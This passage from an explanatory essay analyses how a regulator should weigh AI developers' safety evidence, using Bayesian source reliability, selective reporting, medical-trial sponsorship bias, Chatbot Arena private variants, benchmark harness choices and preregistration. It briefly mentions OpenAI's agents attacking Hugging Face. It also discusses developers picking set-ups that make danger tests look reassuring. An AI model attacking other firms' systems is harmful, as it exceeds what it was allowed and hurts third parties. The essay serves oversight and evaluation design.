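The developer might answer a sceptical regulator by describing a more impressive test, but this works only up to a point. Hahn and colleagues calculated how belief changes when a source with a 60% chance of being reliable reports stronger and stronger evidence. As the likelihood ratio of the evidence increased from 2.25 to about ten trillion, belief rose quickly at first and then levelled out well short of certainty.

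The next table shows the same effect for the filter. The disinterested source and the interested developer from above, both with an r of 0.7, each say that the filter passed a test.

| Test | Regulator sees the pass itself | Disinterested source reports it | Developer reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 90% of good filters and 30% of bad ones | 75% | 68% | 65% |
| Passes 90% of good filters and 10% of bad ones | 90% | 78% | 72% |
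| Passes 99% of good filters and 1% of bad ones | 99% | 84% | 77% |
| Never makes a mistake | 100% | 85% | 78% |

The developer's report of a perfect test raises the regulator's confidence barely more than its report of a very good one, because the regulator's remaining doubt is about the developer. A company with a strong test therefore gains far more from handing over the log than from describing the test in more detail. If an arrangement with outside inspectors raised r from 0.7 to 0.95, the developer's "safe" would bring the regulator's confidence to 95%, even if the company's interest stayed the same.

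### Statements against interest

A statement against interest, which is a report that harms the party making it, is persuasive because it has few explanations other than being true. Out of 1,000 good filters and 1,000 bad ones, the interested developer in the first table would call 15 of the good ones and 715 of the bad ones unsafe, so only about 2% of the filters it calls unsafe are good. Such a report is strong evidence even from a developer that the regulator hardly trusts. With an r of only 0.2, a "safe" report raises the estimated probability that a filter is good from 50% to 56%, but an "unsafe" report lowers it to 14%.

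However, the ratio of 48 depends heavily on how rarely the developer calls a good filter unsafe, which is 15 times in 1,000. The model assumes that a source tracking the truth never makes an honest mistake. If it makes one 5% of the time, the developer calls 50 good filters unsafe instead of 15, the ratio falls to about 14, and the regulator's estimate after hearing "unsafe" is 7%. The same error rate hardly affects the estimate after hearing "safe", which is 75% instead of 78%.

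The regulator may also have misjudged what the developer wants. A company may admit a fault in an old filter to sell a new one, or call its own model dangerous because customers will take that as a sign that it is capable. If the developer gains about as much from saying "unsafe" as from saying "safe", its value of a is closer to 0.5, and the ratio is 5.7 instead of 48.

Disclosures required by law need separate treatment. Suppose a statute fines companies heavily for failing to report a suspected fault, and careful lawyers respond by reporting every suspicion. A company might then send a report for 90% of bad filters and 30% of good ones. Such a report has a ratio of only 3, so it lowers the estimate to 25%. If the law instead requires companies to report only faults they have confirmed, a report could be almost as convincing as a voluntary one. The regulator has to know which kind of rule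 produced the report.

Compulsion matters more for what the regulator concludes about the company's honesty. Suppose half of all developers are candid and half are evasive, and one of them finds a serious fault. If nobody outside knows, a candid developer reports the fault 80% of the time and an evasive one 5% of the time. A developer that reports it is then 94% likely to be candid, and the regulator can reasonably believe more of what it says next. Now suppose a newspaper will publish the story tomorrow, and 95% of candid developers report the fault today, but so do 80% of evasive ones, who would rather announce it themselves. A developer that reports the fault is now only 54% likely to be candid, barely above the initial 50%, although the fault is just as real.

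A company that discloses a fault before a newspaper reports it can choose how to describe the fault, and it benefits if people accept its version before they read a worse one. Saying "the filter failed in a few cases" hurts the company compared with saying nothing, but helps it if the newspaper is about to report thousands of failures. A regulator can accept that the filter failed and treat "a few" as an ordinary self-serving claim.

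The same distinctions apply to OpenAI after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. A company gains almost nothing by falsely saying that its own agents attacked another firm, so a regulator could take OpenAI's word that it happened. But the admission is weak evidence that OpenAI would report an incident only its own staff could see, because Hugging Face could examine its own systems and publish what it found. If a developer in this position adds that the attack happened only because of how it had set up a test, the regulator should give that explanation much less weight, because it makes the developer's products look safer.

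OpenAI's later remark that rigorous safety cases will be hard to achieve for AI is better judged on its technical merits, which outsiders can debate without relying on the company's word. The remark sounds like another statement against interest because OpenAI was recommending the method, but it also lowers what regulators can expect from OpenAI's own safety cases. The company therefore had a reason to say it whether or not it was true.

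### Whether people reason this way

The formula multiplies source and content, so the same improvement in the evidence should count for more when it comes from a better source. Hahn and colleagues found this effect in their sixth-form students' ratings, pooled over four topics that ranged from the safety of a drug to whether a shop had a certain dress.

Their second experiment tested whether people changed their own minds. They asked 120 Cardiff undergraduates to rate from 0 to 10 how strongly they believed that an energy drink called Fizz would give them more energy, before and after reading an argument for that claim. The argument came from either an independent consumer watchdog or a junk email. A strong version cited repeated scientific tests and the ingredients, a weaker one quoted athletes, and a very weak one praised the bubbles and the name.

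The source made a significant difference only for the middle version, which moved the students further when it came from the watchdog. Hahn and colleagues point out that the Bayesian account allows for this, since the source can matter more or less depending on how convincing the whole argument is. The experiment is therefore a weak test of that account, because many results would have fitted it. The result for the strong version is uncomfortable for regulators, because a junk email full of precise percentages persuaded the students about as well as a watchdog did, and anyone can invent percentages. With only 20 students in each group, though, the experiment could have missed a real difference.

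The students' average belief after reading the watchdog's strong argument was 7.6 out of 10. This could be the levelling out that the formula predicts, or, as Hahn and colleagues acknowledge, people may dislike using the ends of a scale.

Harris, Hahn and colleagues (*The appeal to expert opinion*, 2016) tested a more detailed model with separate numbers for a source's expertise and trustworthiness. The distinction is useful for the filter because the developer scores high on expertise and lower on trustworthiness. In two experiments, people rated how convincing a claim was after an expert had supported it, and their ratings were "broadly consistent" with the model's predictions.

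Madsen (2016), in *Trump supported it?!*, applied a similar model to real politicians. In the summer of 2015, Madsen asked 252 American voters to rate the trustworthiness and expertise of five presidential candidates. The voters then judged how likely an unnamed policy was to be good after hearing that one of the candidates supported or attacked it. The model had no numbers that Madsen could adjust afterwards to improve the fit. It still accounted for 82% of the variation in the average answers, but only 46% of the variation between individuals when the candidate supported the policy and 32% when the candidate attacked it.

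The voters started from a probability of about 50%. Bernie Sanders's support raised it to 65% on average, while Donald Trump's lowered it to 31%. Most of the voters were Democrats, so the drop isn't surprising, but the formula above can't produce it. In that model, an unreliable source speaks at random, so at worst its support leaves the probability unchanged. In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau identifies this treatment as a limitation of Bovens and Hartmann's model.

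A regulator should be wary of copying Madsen's voters. If a developer says "safe" about every filter, good or bad, the statement has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. The regulator should treat "safe" as a sign of danger only if the developer says it more often about bad filters than about good ones, and even a dishonest company seldom has a reason to call its good filters unsafe.

Other experiments support the model less strongly. *Source Reliability and the Conjunction Fallacy* describes tests of whether it explains the error of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. People did infer a source's reliability from how plausible its statements were, as the model predicts, but two other predictions failed. None of these experiments can show whether the formula gives the *right* weight, which depends on the probability theory and on whether r and a are accurate.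 They do suggest that officials who judge by instinct will be roughly right on average, though individual officials may be far off. Officials may also be good at judging attacks on a witness's character by instinct, since Bhatia and Oaksford (2015), in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, found people very sensitive to whether such evidence is relevant.

### Mizrahi's case against expert opinion

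The philosopher Moti Mizrahi thinks even r is usually too generous. In *You Will Respect My Authoritah!?* (2019), he restates his 2013 case that arguments from expert opinion are weak. He reasons that they are weak unless an expert's judgment makes a claim significantly more likely to be true, and that studies of expert performance suggest it doesn't, because experts are often no more accurate than novices.

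If he is right, an expert's judgment has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and the regulator does not need to estimate r.

Most of Mizrahi's critics have attacked his evidence. He lists Markus Seidel and Douglas Walton among those who deny that the studies show what he says they do. *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* also reports Walton's complaint that Mizrahi leaves out other premises of the argument from expert opinion. An evaluator following Walton would ask, for example, whether the expert works in the right field or whether other experts agree before relying on her opinion. Mizrahi replies that virtually every version of the argument, including Walton's, still relies on the assumption that an expert's judgment is evidence.

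David Botting made a different objection, that doing no better than novices isn't the same as doing no better than chance. Mizrahi answers that novices know nothing about the subject, so they must be guessing and will be right half the time. This is unconvincing, because people who have never studied AI can recognise many requests for help with a weapon. If laypeople and experts both classify 80% of requests correctly, and are equally accurate on harmful and harmless ones, an expert's verdict has a likelihood ratio of 4. That makes it good evidence, even though a layperson's verdict would be just as good. Mizrahi's studies would then justify hiring cheaper assessors, but they wouldn't justify ignoring assessments.

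Replying that an expert is by definition someone who is usually right about her subject wouldn't help a regulator, who would then have to find out which people with degrees and job titles were experts. Mizrahi compares this reply to saying that no true Scotsman would do something, and then denying that anyone who does it is a true Scotsman.

Mizrahi's argument is strongest against predictions and overall judgments. If the developer's head of safety writes that nobody will bypass the filter next year, the regulator should ask how often such predictions have come true, and give little weight to her seniority alone. The argument doesn't apply to statements about what someone saw. Mizrahi distinguishes an expert's opinion from the word of a person who is merely in a position to know, who need not be an expert. An employee who writes that her team ran six tests and submitted two is in that position.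 Her reliability depends on her honesty and on what she saw, which studies of expert forecasters don't measure.

### When disagreement lowers trust

People often judge a source by whether it agrees with what they already believe, which can be sensible. If someone tells you the earth is flat, you should become slightly less sure that it's round and much less inclined to believe them on other matters. But a regulator that does this carelessly can become impossible to correct.

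In *Interpretive Blindness*, Asher and Hunter (2021) imagine a reader who gets all her information about a subject from one source, such as a news channel, and can't check any of it. She starts out 60% sure that the source is trustworthy. She gives each new instalment a probability of 80% if the source is trustworthy and 20% if it isn't. Each instalment therefore multiplies the odds that the source is trustworthy by 4, and her trust rises to 86% after the first, 96% after the second and 99% after the third. This happens even though she has verified nothing, and the new instalments may only repeat the old ones.

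As her trust in her source grows, her belief in a rival account sinks towards zero if she assumes that whatever contradicts the source is false to the extent that the source is trustworthy. If she also assumes that the source covers everything important, her belief in facts it leaves out sinks towards zero too. Asher and Hunter prove that she eventually cannot learn anything that only the rival account supports, even if it is true. They call this interpretive blindness.

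An evaluator required to judge sources by general standards, such as consistency, may still be misled. Asher and Hunter call a body of testimony "argumentatively complete" if its authors can answer any doubt others raise. Such a source can also attack the standards or whoever applies them. A developer with a large policy staff could come close to argumentative completeness, since it can always write another reply.

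A regulator that receives a report from the developer every month and hears from an employee once in three years is at risk of being misled, because a year of good news isn't a track record unless somebody has checked some of it. The weight of each report depends on how the regulator interprets it, and the regulator has no reason to think good news is four times as likely from a trustworthy developer as from an untrustworthy one. In the earlier model, a developer that has a stake in the answer and isn't tracking the truth says "safe" 95% of the time, while one that is tracking it says so only when the filter is good. If the regulator initially gives the filter a 50% chance of being good, hearing "safe" should *lower* its estimate of the developer's reliability from 70% to 55%.

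The regulator can make a second mistake when the employee's letter arrives, by using its own earlier belief against the letter twice. Suppose the regulator is by then 80% sure that the filter meets the standard, and gives the employee an r of 0.7 and an a of 0.5. If she writes that the filter fails, the estimate should fall to 41%. The regulator's trust in her should also fall, from 70% to 48%, because she has said something that seemed improbable. Both changes follow from the same calculation. But an official may reason that the letter comes from someone who is only 48% reliable, discount it again, and arrive at an estimate of 58%. If the office opens an investigation whenever the estimate falls below 50%, it would not open one because of this mistake.

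Even without this mistake, it isn't clear that judging sources by whether they agree with you helps. In *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019) review simulations in which isolated agents who revised their trust this way did about as well as agents who never revised it, and sometimes worse. Their own simulations put 50 agents in a network where they could share beliefs. Those who revised their trust got closer to the truth at first, but in some runs they later split into groups with opposite beliefs, each treating evidence from the other side as support for its own view. When the information was right about two-thirds of the time, the agents with fixed trust eventually overtook them. The agents were very simple, and the outcome varied with how reliable the information was, so the simulations are better evidence that the danger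 exists than of how large it would be in a real office.

The alternative is to revise trust by outcomes, with the regulator raising or lowering r only when it learns independently whether a statement was true. It could rerun one in ten of the developer's reported tests, chosen at random, and adjust the developer's r accordingly. It would likewise raise the employee's r if messages turned up that confirmed her account. Von Sydow and colleagues note that this method assumes the outcome is certain, which it rarely is. The method is also slow, and a first-time whistleblower has no past outcomes to judge by.

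In her case, the regulator can at least set r and a before it knows what she says. This reverses the order of staged reading. One official sets the two numbers based on her position and access, and then another opens the letter and does the calculation once. If the first official later wants to lower the numbers, he has to give a reason other than her disagreement with the developer.

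## Looking for results the submitter left out

A developer can submit only true statements and still mislead the regulator, because it chooses which results to send. Suppose its filter failed four of five tests, and it submits a complete and genuine log of the one pass. The regulator can check every number in that log, mark it as recomputed, and find nothing false to count against the developer's reliability. This is selective reporting, and an evaluator can detect it only by looking for results missing from the submission.

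### How the number of attempts changes a result

Suppose two developers each send the regulator one page showing that their filter passed a short test. Good filters pass this test 90% of the time, and bad ones pass it 30% of the time. One developer, the committed one, had told the regulator beforehand that it would run the test once and report the result either way. The other, the persistent one, allowed itself up to five attempts, stopped at the first pass, and left any failures out of its report.

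The committed developer's page has the same likelihood ratio as the regulator's own test, 3, and raises the probability from 50% to 75%.

For the persistent developer, the regulator has to work out how often a filter would pass at least once in five attempts. A good filter fails all five only once in 100,000 times. A bad one fails all five about 17% of the time, so the developer can show a pass for a bad filter 83% of the time:

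likelihood ratio = (1 − 0.1⁵) / (1 − 0.7⁵) = 0.99999 / 0.83193 ≈ 1.2

The same page now raises the probability only to 55%.

| Attempts allowed | Good filters with a pass to show | Bad filters with a pass to show | Likelihood ratio | Probability after seeing the pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 3.0 | 75% |
| 2 | 99% | 51% | 1.9 | 66% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 66% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 83% | 1.2 | 55% |
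| 10 | over 99.9% | 97% | 1.03 | 51% |

Often the regulator doesn't know which kind of developer wrote the page. If it thinks the two kinds are equally likely, the ratio is about 1.7 and the probability rises to 63%. Anything it learns about the developer's habits should change that figure, so in this case it has to take the source into account. It could ignore the source if the page gave a complete and verifiable list of attempts.

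The persistent developer has a reason not to supply that list. Suppose its filter failed once and then passed. An evaluator who knew this would multiply the pass's ratio of 3 by the failure's ratio of 1/7, and her estimate would drop to 30%. The developer can keep her estimate at 55% by leaving out the failure, without writing anything untrue.

This arithmetic assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of passing. If a bad filter gives the same replies to the same requests every time, repeating the test won't change the result. But a developer can draw a new sample of requests, adjust a setting or change how it scores partial answers, and the regulator should count each of these as another attempt.

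### What sponsors' studies look like

Medical researchers have compared thousands of studies to see whether the sponsor makes a difference. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Andreas Lundh and four colleagues reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence. Each paper compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies funded by others.

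Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to report favourable results on whether the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 in 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 in 100 company studies would. Company studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions, and their conclusions agreed less often with their own results. The review had only four papers on harms, and they didn't show whether sponsorship made a difference.

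Yet the review found no difference between the company studies and the others on three standard checks of method: how they assigned patients to treatments, how many patients they lost track of, and how often they seemed to report outcomes selectively. The company studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and staff from knowing who gets which treatment. Lundh and his colleagues concluded that there is an industry bias that the standard checks can't explain.

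Part of the difference could have an innocent explanation, since companies may pay for large trials only of drugs that already look promising. Nobody assigned sponsors to studies at random. The review rated its evidence as moderate quality for results and low quality for conclusions.

If all of it is bias, though, a ratio of 1.27 is large. Suppose half of all drugs work, and independent studies favour 90% of the ones that work and 30% of the ones that don't. Independent studies then favour 60% of drugs overall, and company studies, at 1.27 times that rate, favour 76%. If company studies still favour 90% of the working drugs, they must also favour 62% of the useless ones, so the likelihood ratio of a favourable study falls from 3 to 1.4. On these invented figures, the American doctors who marked down company-funded trials were right to do so. The review doesn't show how much they should have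 marked them down, because the papers that measured the size of drugs' effects reported it in too many different ways to combine.

### Whether funding is a bias in itself

Cochrane gives its reviewers a standard tool for rating each trial's risk of bias as low, unclear or high under several headings. In 2013 two researchers argued over whether funding should be one of them.

Lisa Bero, who studies commercial influence on research and later co-wrote the 2017 review, thought it should. She argued that funding fits the definition of a bias, and that researchers had measured its effect, which the existing headings didn't capture. She also pointed out that funding can distort the evidence on a drug even when companies have paid for every trial, leaving reviewers no independent trials for comparison. She said her opponents assumed that reviewers could identify every way a sponsor influences a trial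 and measure each one perfectly.

In *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source* (2013), the medical statistician Jonathan Sterne said that companies' trials tend to be run by skilled professionals following documented procedures, and that there was little evidence of worse methods or more fraud. He said bias came mainly from outcomes and whole trials that companies didn't report, and from what they chose to compare their drugs with. If a company publishes five trials with favorable results and hides three with unfavorable ones, each of the five may be accurate, but a reviewer who treats their average as the whole record will be misled. Sterne therefore wanted to assess missing results for the collection of trials rather than for each trial separately. He said company funding was no reason in itself to dismiss evidence, but might be a reason "to search particularly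 hard" for what was missing and to look closely at the comparisons.

The 2017 review gives both Bero and Sterne some support. It found a bias that the headings missed, as Bero had said. But it found no difference in selective outcome reporting, and Sterne had already complained that the tool measured this badly, with reviewers often writing "unclear" and disagreeing with one another.

The funder's name matters less to a regulator that can demand the full records than to a doctor reading an abstract, mostly because the regulator can find results that were left out. If the regulator rated every company-funded test as high risk, nearly all its evidence would get the same rating, so the rating wouldn't help it distinguish one test from another.

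Without a common method, Cochrane reviewers handled trial funding inconsistently. In *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)*, Lundh and Hróbjartsson (2019) reported that 32 of 100 Cochrane reviews had included funding in the risk-of-bias ratings anyway, either under "other bias" or under a separate heading. In a different sample of 151 reviews, only 30% stated who had funded the trials. One review they cite rated all 131 of its trials at high risk of bias, including every industry trial, and called the evidence very low in quality. Another found no substantial difference between industry-funded trials and the rest, though it included few trials without industry funding.

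### Vioxx and the missing comparison

Sterne's main example was Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck. Older painkillers of its type could cause ulcers and bleeding, and Merck sold Vioxx as gentler on the stomach. In 2000, Merck's VIGOR trial compared it with one of the older drugs, naproxen. Patients on Vioxx had fewer ulcer complications but five times the risk of a heart attack (confidence interval 1.7 to 14.5).

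The trial's authors wrote that this was consistent with naproxen protecting the heart. Eleven of the 13 principal authors had financial ties to Merck, and the other two worked there. The trial gave nobody a placebo, so it couldn't show whether naproxen protected the heart or Vioxx harmed it. But if Vioxx had no effect on the heart, naproxen must have had a large one, preventing about four heart attacks in five, or about two in five at the lowest end of the interval.

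Merck issued a press release in May 2001 reaffirming the "favourable cardiovascular safety" of Vioxx. It withdrew the drug in September 2004, after a trial it had not yet published also found an increased cardiovascular risk. By then an estimated 80 million people had taken Vioxx.

VIGOR's published results included the heart attacks, which Sterne says were "staring the scientific community in the face". But readers had no comparison with anything other than naproxen, a choice Sterne thinks Merck's interests probably influenced. A high-risk rating for the trial might have led readers to doubt its finding about ulcers, which was sound. A supporter of Bero could reply that the rating might also have made readers quicker to doubt the naproxen explanation for the heart attacks.

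Developers of safety filters can choose a flattering comparison too. Suppose a developer accurately reports that its new filter lets through 60% fewer dangerous requests than last year's. If last year's filter let through 10 in 100 and the standard allows 1, the new filter lets through 4 and still doesn't meet the standard. The regulator should ask how the new filter compares with the standard and with the best filter anyone else sells.

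### Recording concern separately from bias

Since the 2017 review, Lundh and three colleagues have led the development of TACIT, a tool for assessing conflicts of interest in every trial while keeping the answer separate from the rating for bias. *Development of a Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)*, by Lundh, Boutron and colleagues, describes how a reviewer answers a series of questions and then decides whether there is "notable concern" about the funder, about the main academic researchers, and about the trial as a whole. The reviewer also records whether there was enough information to decide. A group of 20 experts held its final meeting on the tool in May 2025. Cochrane's *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)* page offers reviewers an unpublished version, with a paper planned for early 2026.

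The reviewer can then calculate her result with and without the trials that raise concern. A regulator could do the same with a developer's tests. Suppose the regulator estimates a 90% chance that the filter meets the standard when it counts all the tests, and 60% when it excludes the ones the developer chose. If it needs 80% to approve the release, its decision depends on those tests, and it should spend its time looking for results the developer left out. If both estimates are above 80%, it can probably spend that time elsewhere.

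This follows Sterne's advice and gives Bero a question that every reviewer must answer. It doesn't deal with her hardest case, in which the developer ran all the tests and removing them leaves no results to calculate with.

### When silence counts as bad news

Economists have worked out when a regulator could learn the missing results without searching for them. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that a seller that can prove its product's quality may have nothing to gain by keeping quiet.

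Suppose a developer knows what share of dangerous requests its filter stops. The regulator thinks 95, 96, 97, 98 and 99% are equally likely. The developer can prove the true figure by handing over the filter's log, or it can say nothing, but it can't forge the log.

1. If the regulator assumed that a silent developer had an average filter, it would put the figure at 97%. Developers at 98% and 99% would do better to disclose.
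2. Only developers at 95, 96 and 97% would then stay silent, and their average is 96%. The developer at 97% would now disclose.
3. Silence would then suggest an average of 95.5%, so the developer at 96% would disclose too.
4. Only the developer at 95% has nothing to gain by disclosing, so the regulator can take silence to mean 95%.

The result assumes that the regulator knows the developer has the log and wants its figure to look high, that the log is genuine, and that the developer can hand it over without expense or other burden. It also assumes that the regulator draws the inference, which the Dutch psychiatrists seem not to have done when they rated a company's abstract much as they would any other.

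In practice, the assumption about which results the developer has is often the first to fail. Suppose the developer would show a pass on the regulator's short test and hide a failure. If the regulator knows the developer ran the test, silence means failure, and the regulator's estimate falls from 50% to 12.5%. If there is an even chance that nobody ran the test, silence lowers the estimate only to 39%. The developer therefore benefits when outsiders can't tell which tests it has run.

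Disclosure can also harm a developer with good results, since attackers may learn from a full log which requests nearly got through. A regulator shouldn't treat withholding the log as evidence of failure if the developer's only other choice was to publish it. If the regulator offers to read the log in confidence and the developer still refuses, the risk of helping attackers is a much weaker excuse.

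Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that competition can make up for a decision-maker who is too trusting to make such inferences. Suppose that whatever mistake the regulator is about to make, at least one informed party would prefer the correct decision and can prove what the others omitted. Then even a regulator that believes whatever it is shown will end up deciding correctly.

Those conditions are hard to meet. A rival company would like the filter rejected, but it doesn't have the developer's logs. The employee may know about the missing tests but be unable to prove their results. She can still help by convincing the regulator that a particular test took place. If the regulator then asks for the result and the developer says nothing, the estimate can fall from 39% towards 12.5%, even though the regulator hasn't relied on her for the result.

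Competition among developers may not help a standards committee find omitted results. Ten developers can be rivals in the market and still all prefer a test that leaves out the languages in which their filters do badly. None of them then has a reason to produce evidence about those languages, so the committee would have to invite someone who does.

### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena shows how selective reporting works when each result is genuine. On this website, people type a request, read replies from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into a score for each model, and companies advertise their models' ranks.

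*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about two million of these contests. It found that companies could privately test several unreleased variants of a model and then have only their preferred one listed on the public leaderboard. It identified 27 private variants from Meta in the weeks before Llama 4's release, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025.

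Each score depends partly on how good the model is and partly on luck in which requests and voters it got, so the highest of several scores tends to be a lucky one. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097.

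LMArena, the organisation behind the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company exploits this noise when it picks its best score. With a margin of about 20 points either side, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score roughly 20 points too high.

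LMArena had a better answer about how long the advantage lasts. New votes keep arriving after a model's release, and they don't depend on the luck that got it chosen. LMArena estimated that a company that tested 50 variants would gain only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and less as more votes came in. It also pointed out that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily. Their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 from 20 variants in another, so I wouldn't rely on either number.

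If the 27 variants differ in quality, some of the company's gain is real, because testing helps it find and release a better model. LMArena considers this a good thing. It had first replied to the paper that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison thought this reply skipped over the paper's point, and it does leave out the advantage of choosing a model after seeing the scores.

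Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since many of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. As Milgrom and Roberts would predict, readers learned more from the quarrel than they would have from either party alone, but they still can't resolve every disagreement. Singh and colleagues say Cohere entered four private variants for the study and none before that, while LMArena says it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January, counting models that handle images.

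LMArena has since changed some of its rules. Under the policy it published in September 2025, a score from private testing stays "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after release. By April 2026, the site, now called Arena, also required companies with pre-release scores to confirm in writing that the model they tested was the one they would release. These changes reduce the effects of luck and make it harder to substitute another model. But under the September policy, companies could still test several variants and withdraw them, and they received the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every score permanently.

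### Two scores for one model

A developer can also choose the set-up for a test. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that a player has to work out without instructions. The difference came from the harness, the software around a model that controls, among other things, what it can remember between moves.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores from two harnesses on the day of the launch. Astra scored 62.7% with the organisation's standard harness, which gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other harness uses OpenAI-designed features that preserve the model's reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. Astra scored 99.9% with it, and the run cost less.

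Constantin (2026) explains in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that many reports then compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol had got that score with the standard harness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI had tested Sol with similar memory features in July and reported 38.3%.

| Model | Standard harness | With OpenAI's memory features |
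|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Astra's score is about 8 times Sol's with the standard harness and 2.6 times Sol's with OpenAI's features, although OpenAI's test of Sol may have differed in other ways. In the comparison that spread, Astra's score was nearly 13 times Sol's.

The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, but OpenAI's features may be closer to what its customers use. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, told The Decoder that he considers a company's general-purpose settings fair if every customer can use them and the company did not develop them for the benchmark. He accepts the less even comparisons that result, as long as the settings and cost are clearly reported.

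For a safety claim, the developer may instead benefit from weaker performance. A company advertising its model wants the harness that makes it perform best. If the same company has to show that the model can't help with an attack, a harness that discards the model's earlier work will give a more reassuring result. The regulator should ask for the danger tests to be run in the most capable set-up that customers could have, and check whether the developer's advertisements rely on a more capable one.

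### Registering tests in advance

The remedy is to make developers announce their tests before they know the results. Medical journals were slow to require the same of clinical trials. In 1999, the editors of the *BMJ* and the *Lancet* called the case for registering all trials unanswerable. In September 2004, the month Merck withdrew Vioxx, several leading journals announced that they would stop publishing trials that weren't registered at the start.

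For the filter, registration could work like this:

1. Before the test, the developer files a plan with the regulator. It identifies the exact version of the filter and gives the harness, the number of runs, the scoring rule, the comparison and the date.
2. The regulator stores the plan where nobody can edit it. The developer may add a change with a reason, but the original stays visible.
3. The developer reports every registered run by a deadline, including failures and runs that it abandoned.
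4. If a result is overdue and the developer can't show why, the regulator treats the run as a failure.

A single registered pass again has a ratio of 3, because the developer had no other attempt to choose from. Registration also lets the regulator know which results exist, which was the weakest assumption in Grossman and Milgrom's argument. It preserves earlier figures too. Constantin reports that OpenAI revised five of Astra's published metrics after launch. There can be good reasons for a revision, and a dated record lets readers judge them.

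A developer could still practise in secret and register the test only once it knows that the filter will pass. If the registered test uses the same requests as the practice runs, the pass is worth little more than the persistent developer's page. If the regulator draws requests that the developer hasn't seen, a bad filter still passes only 30% of the time, however often the developer has practised, and the ratio stays at 3. New votes on the leaderboard help for the same reason. So the regulator should keep the requests to itself until the day of the test.

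Registering a plan doesn't fix its flaws. Merck could have registered VIGOR in full, with naproxen as the comparison, and readers would have had the same difficulty interpreting the heart attacks. The regulator therefore has to be able to reject a plan before the test, as journals can with registered reports.

It should also consider unregistered evidence. The employee couldn't have registered a test that her managers ran, and people often find a filter's worst weaknesses by accident.

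But critics can select results too. Suppose an outsider sends the regulator twenty requests that get past the filter. If she tried 25, the filter missed 80% of them. If she tried 10,000, it stopped 99.8%, which is better than the standard requires. The regulator should ask her how many she tried, just as it asks the developer how many tests it ran. It can't use her answer to calculate the filter's score on the prescribed test, because she was looking for weaknesses, not sampling ordinary requests. Whatever her answer, the twenty requests remain a problem because anyone who learns them can use them.

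## Setting the standard of proof by what the submitter stands to gain

Registration stops a developer from choosing which results to report, but the developer still chooses whether to apply. If approval is worth enough money, a developer may pay for a test that it expects to fail, because it might pass by chance. The more developers do this, the less the regulator can learn from a pass, even when every result is genuine and complete.

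Economists call this a principal-agent problem. One party (the principal, here a regulator) sets terms for another (the agent, here a company) that knows more and wants something different. Tetenov (2012), in *Statistical hypothesis testing and private information*, applied the idea to the approval of new drugs and government programmes. Tetenov assumes that the company gains from approval even if its product does harm, knows more than the regulator about the product's quality, and must pay for the test in advance.

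### When a useless drug is worth testing

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a drug company pays $10 million for a trial. A useless drug has a 5% chance of approval and a good one an 80% chance. The company knows which kind it has, but the regulator doesn't.

Suppose a trial costs $10 million and a useless drug has a 5% chance of approval. If approval earns $100 million, a company with a useless drug can expect to earn $5 million and lose $5 million after paying for the trial, so it doesn't apply, and every approved drug is good. If approval earns $1 billion, the same company can expect to earn $50 million, a gain of $40 million after the trial, so it applies. If there are 20 useless drugs for each good one, and a good drug has an 80% chance of approval, an average of one useless drug is approved for every 0.8 good ones, so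 56% of approved drugs are useless.

The trial is equally accurate in both cases. A good drug is 16 times as likely to pass as a useless one, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 16. The profit affects who applies, and so changes the odds, before the trial, that a drug is good. With $1 billion at stake, those odds are 1 to 20. A pass raises them to 16 to 20, which is a 44% chance that the approved drug is good. A regulator that ignores what applicants stand to gain will start from the wrong probability.

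The break-even rule follows from the same arithmetic. A company with a useless product expects to earn the false-approval rate (the chance that a useless product passes) times the profit from approval. It has no reason to apply if this is no more than the cost of the test:

false-approval rate × profit ≤ cost

false-approval rate ≤ cost / profit

Profit here means what the company earns before subtracting the cost of the test. In the example, the highest safe rate is 10% when approval earns $100 million and 1% when it earns $1 billion. If the regulator cuts the rate to 0.5% in the second case, a company with a useless drug again expects to lose $5 million.

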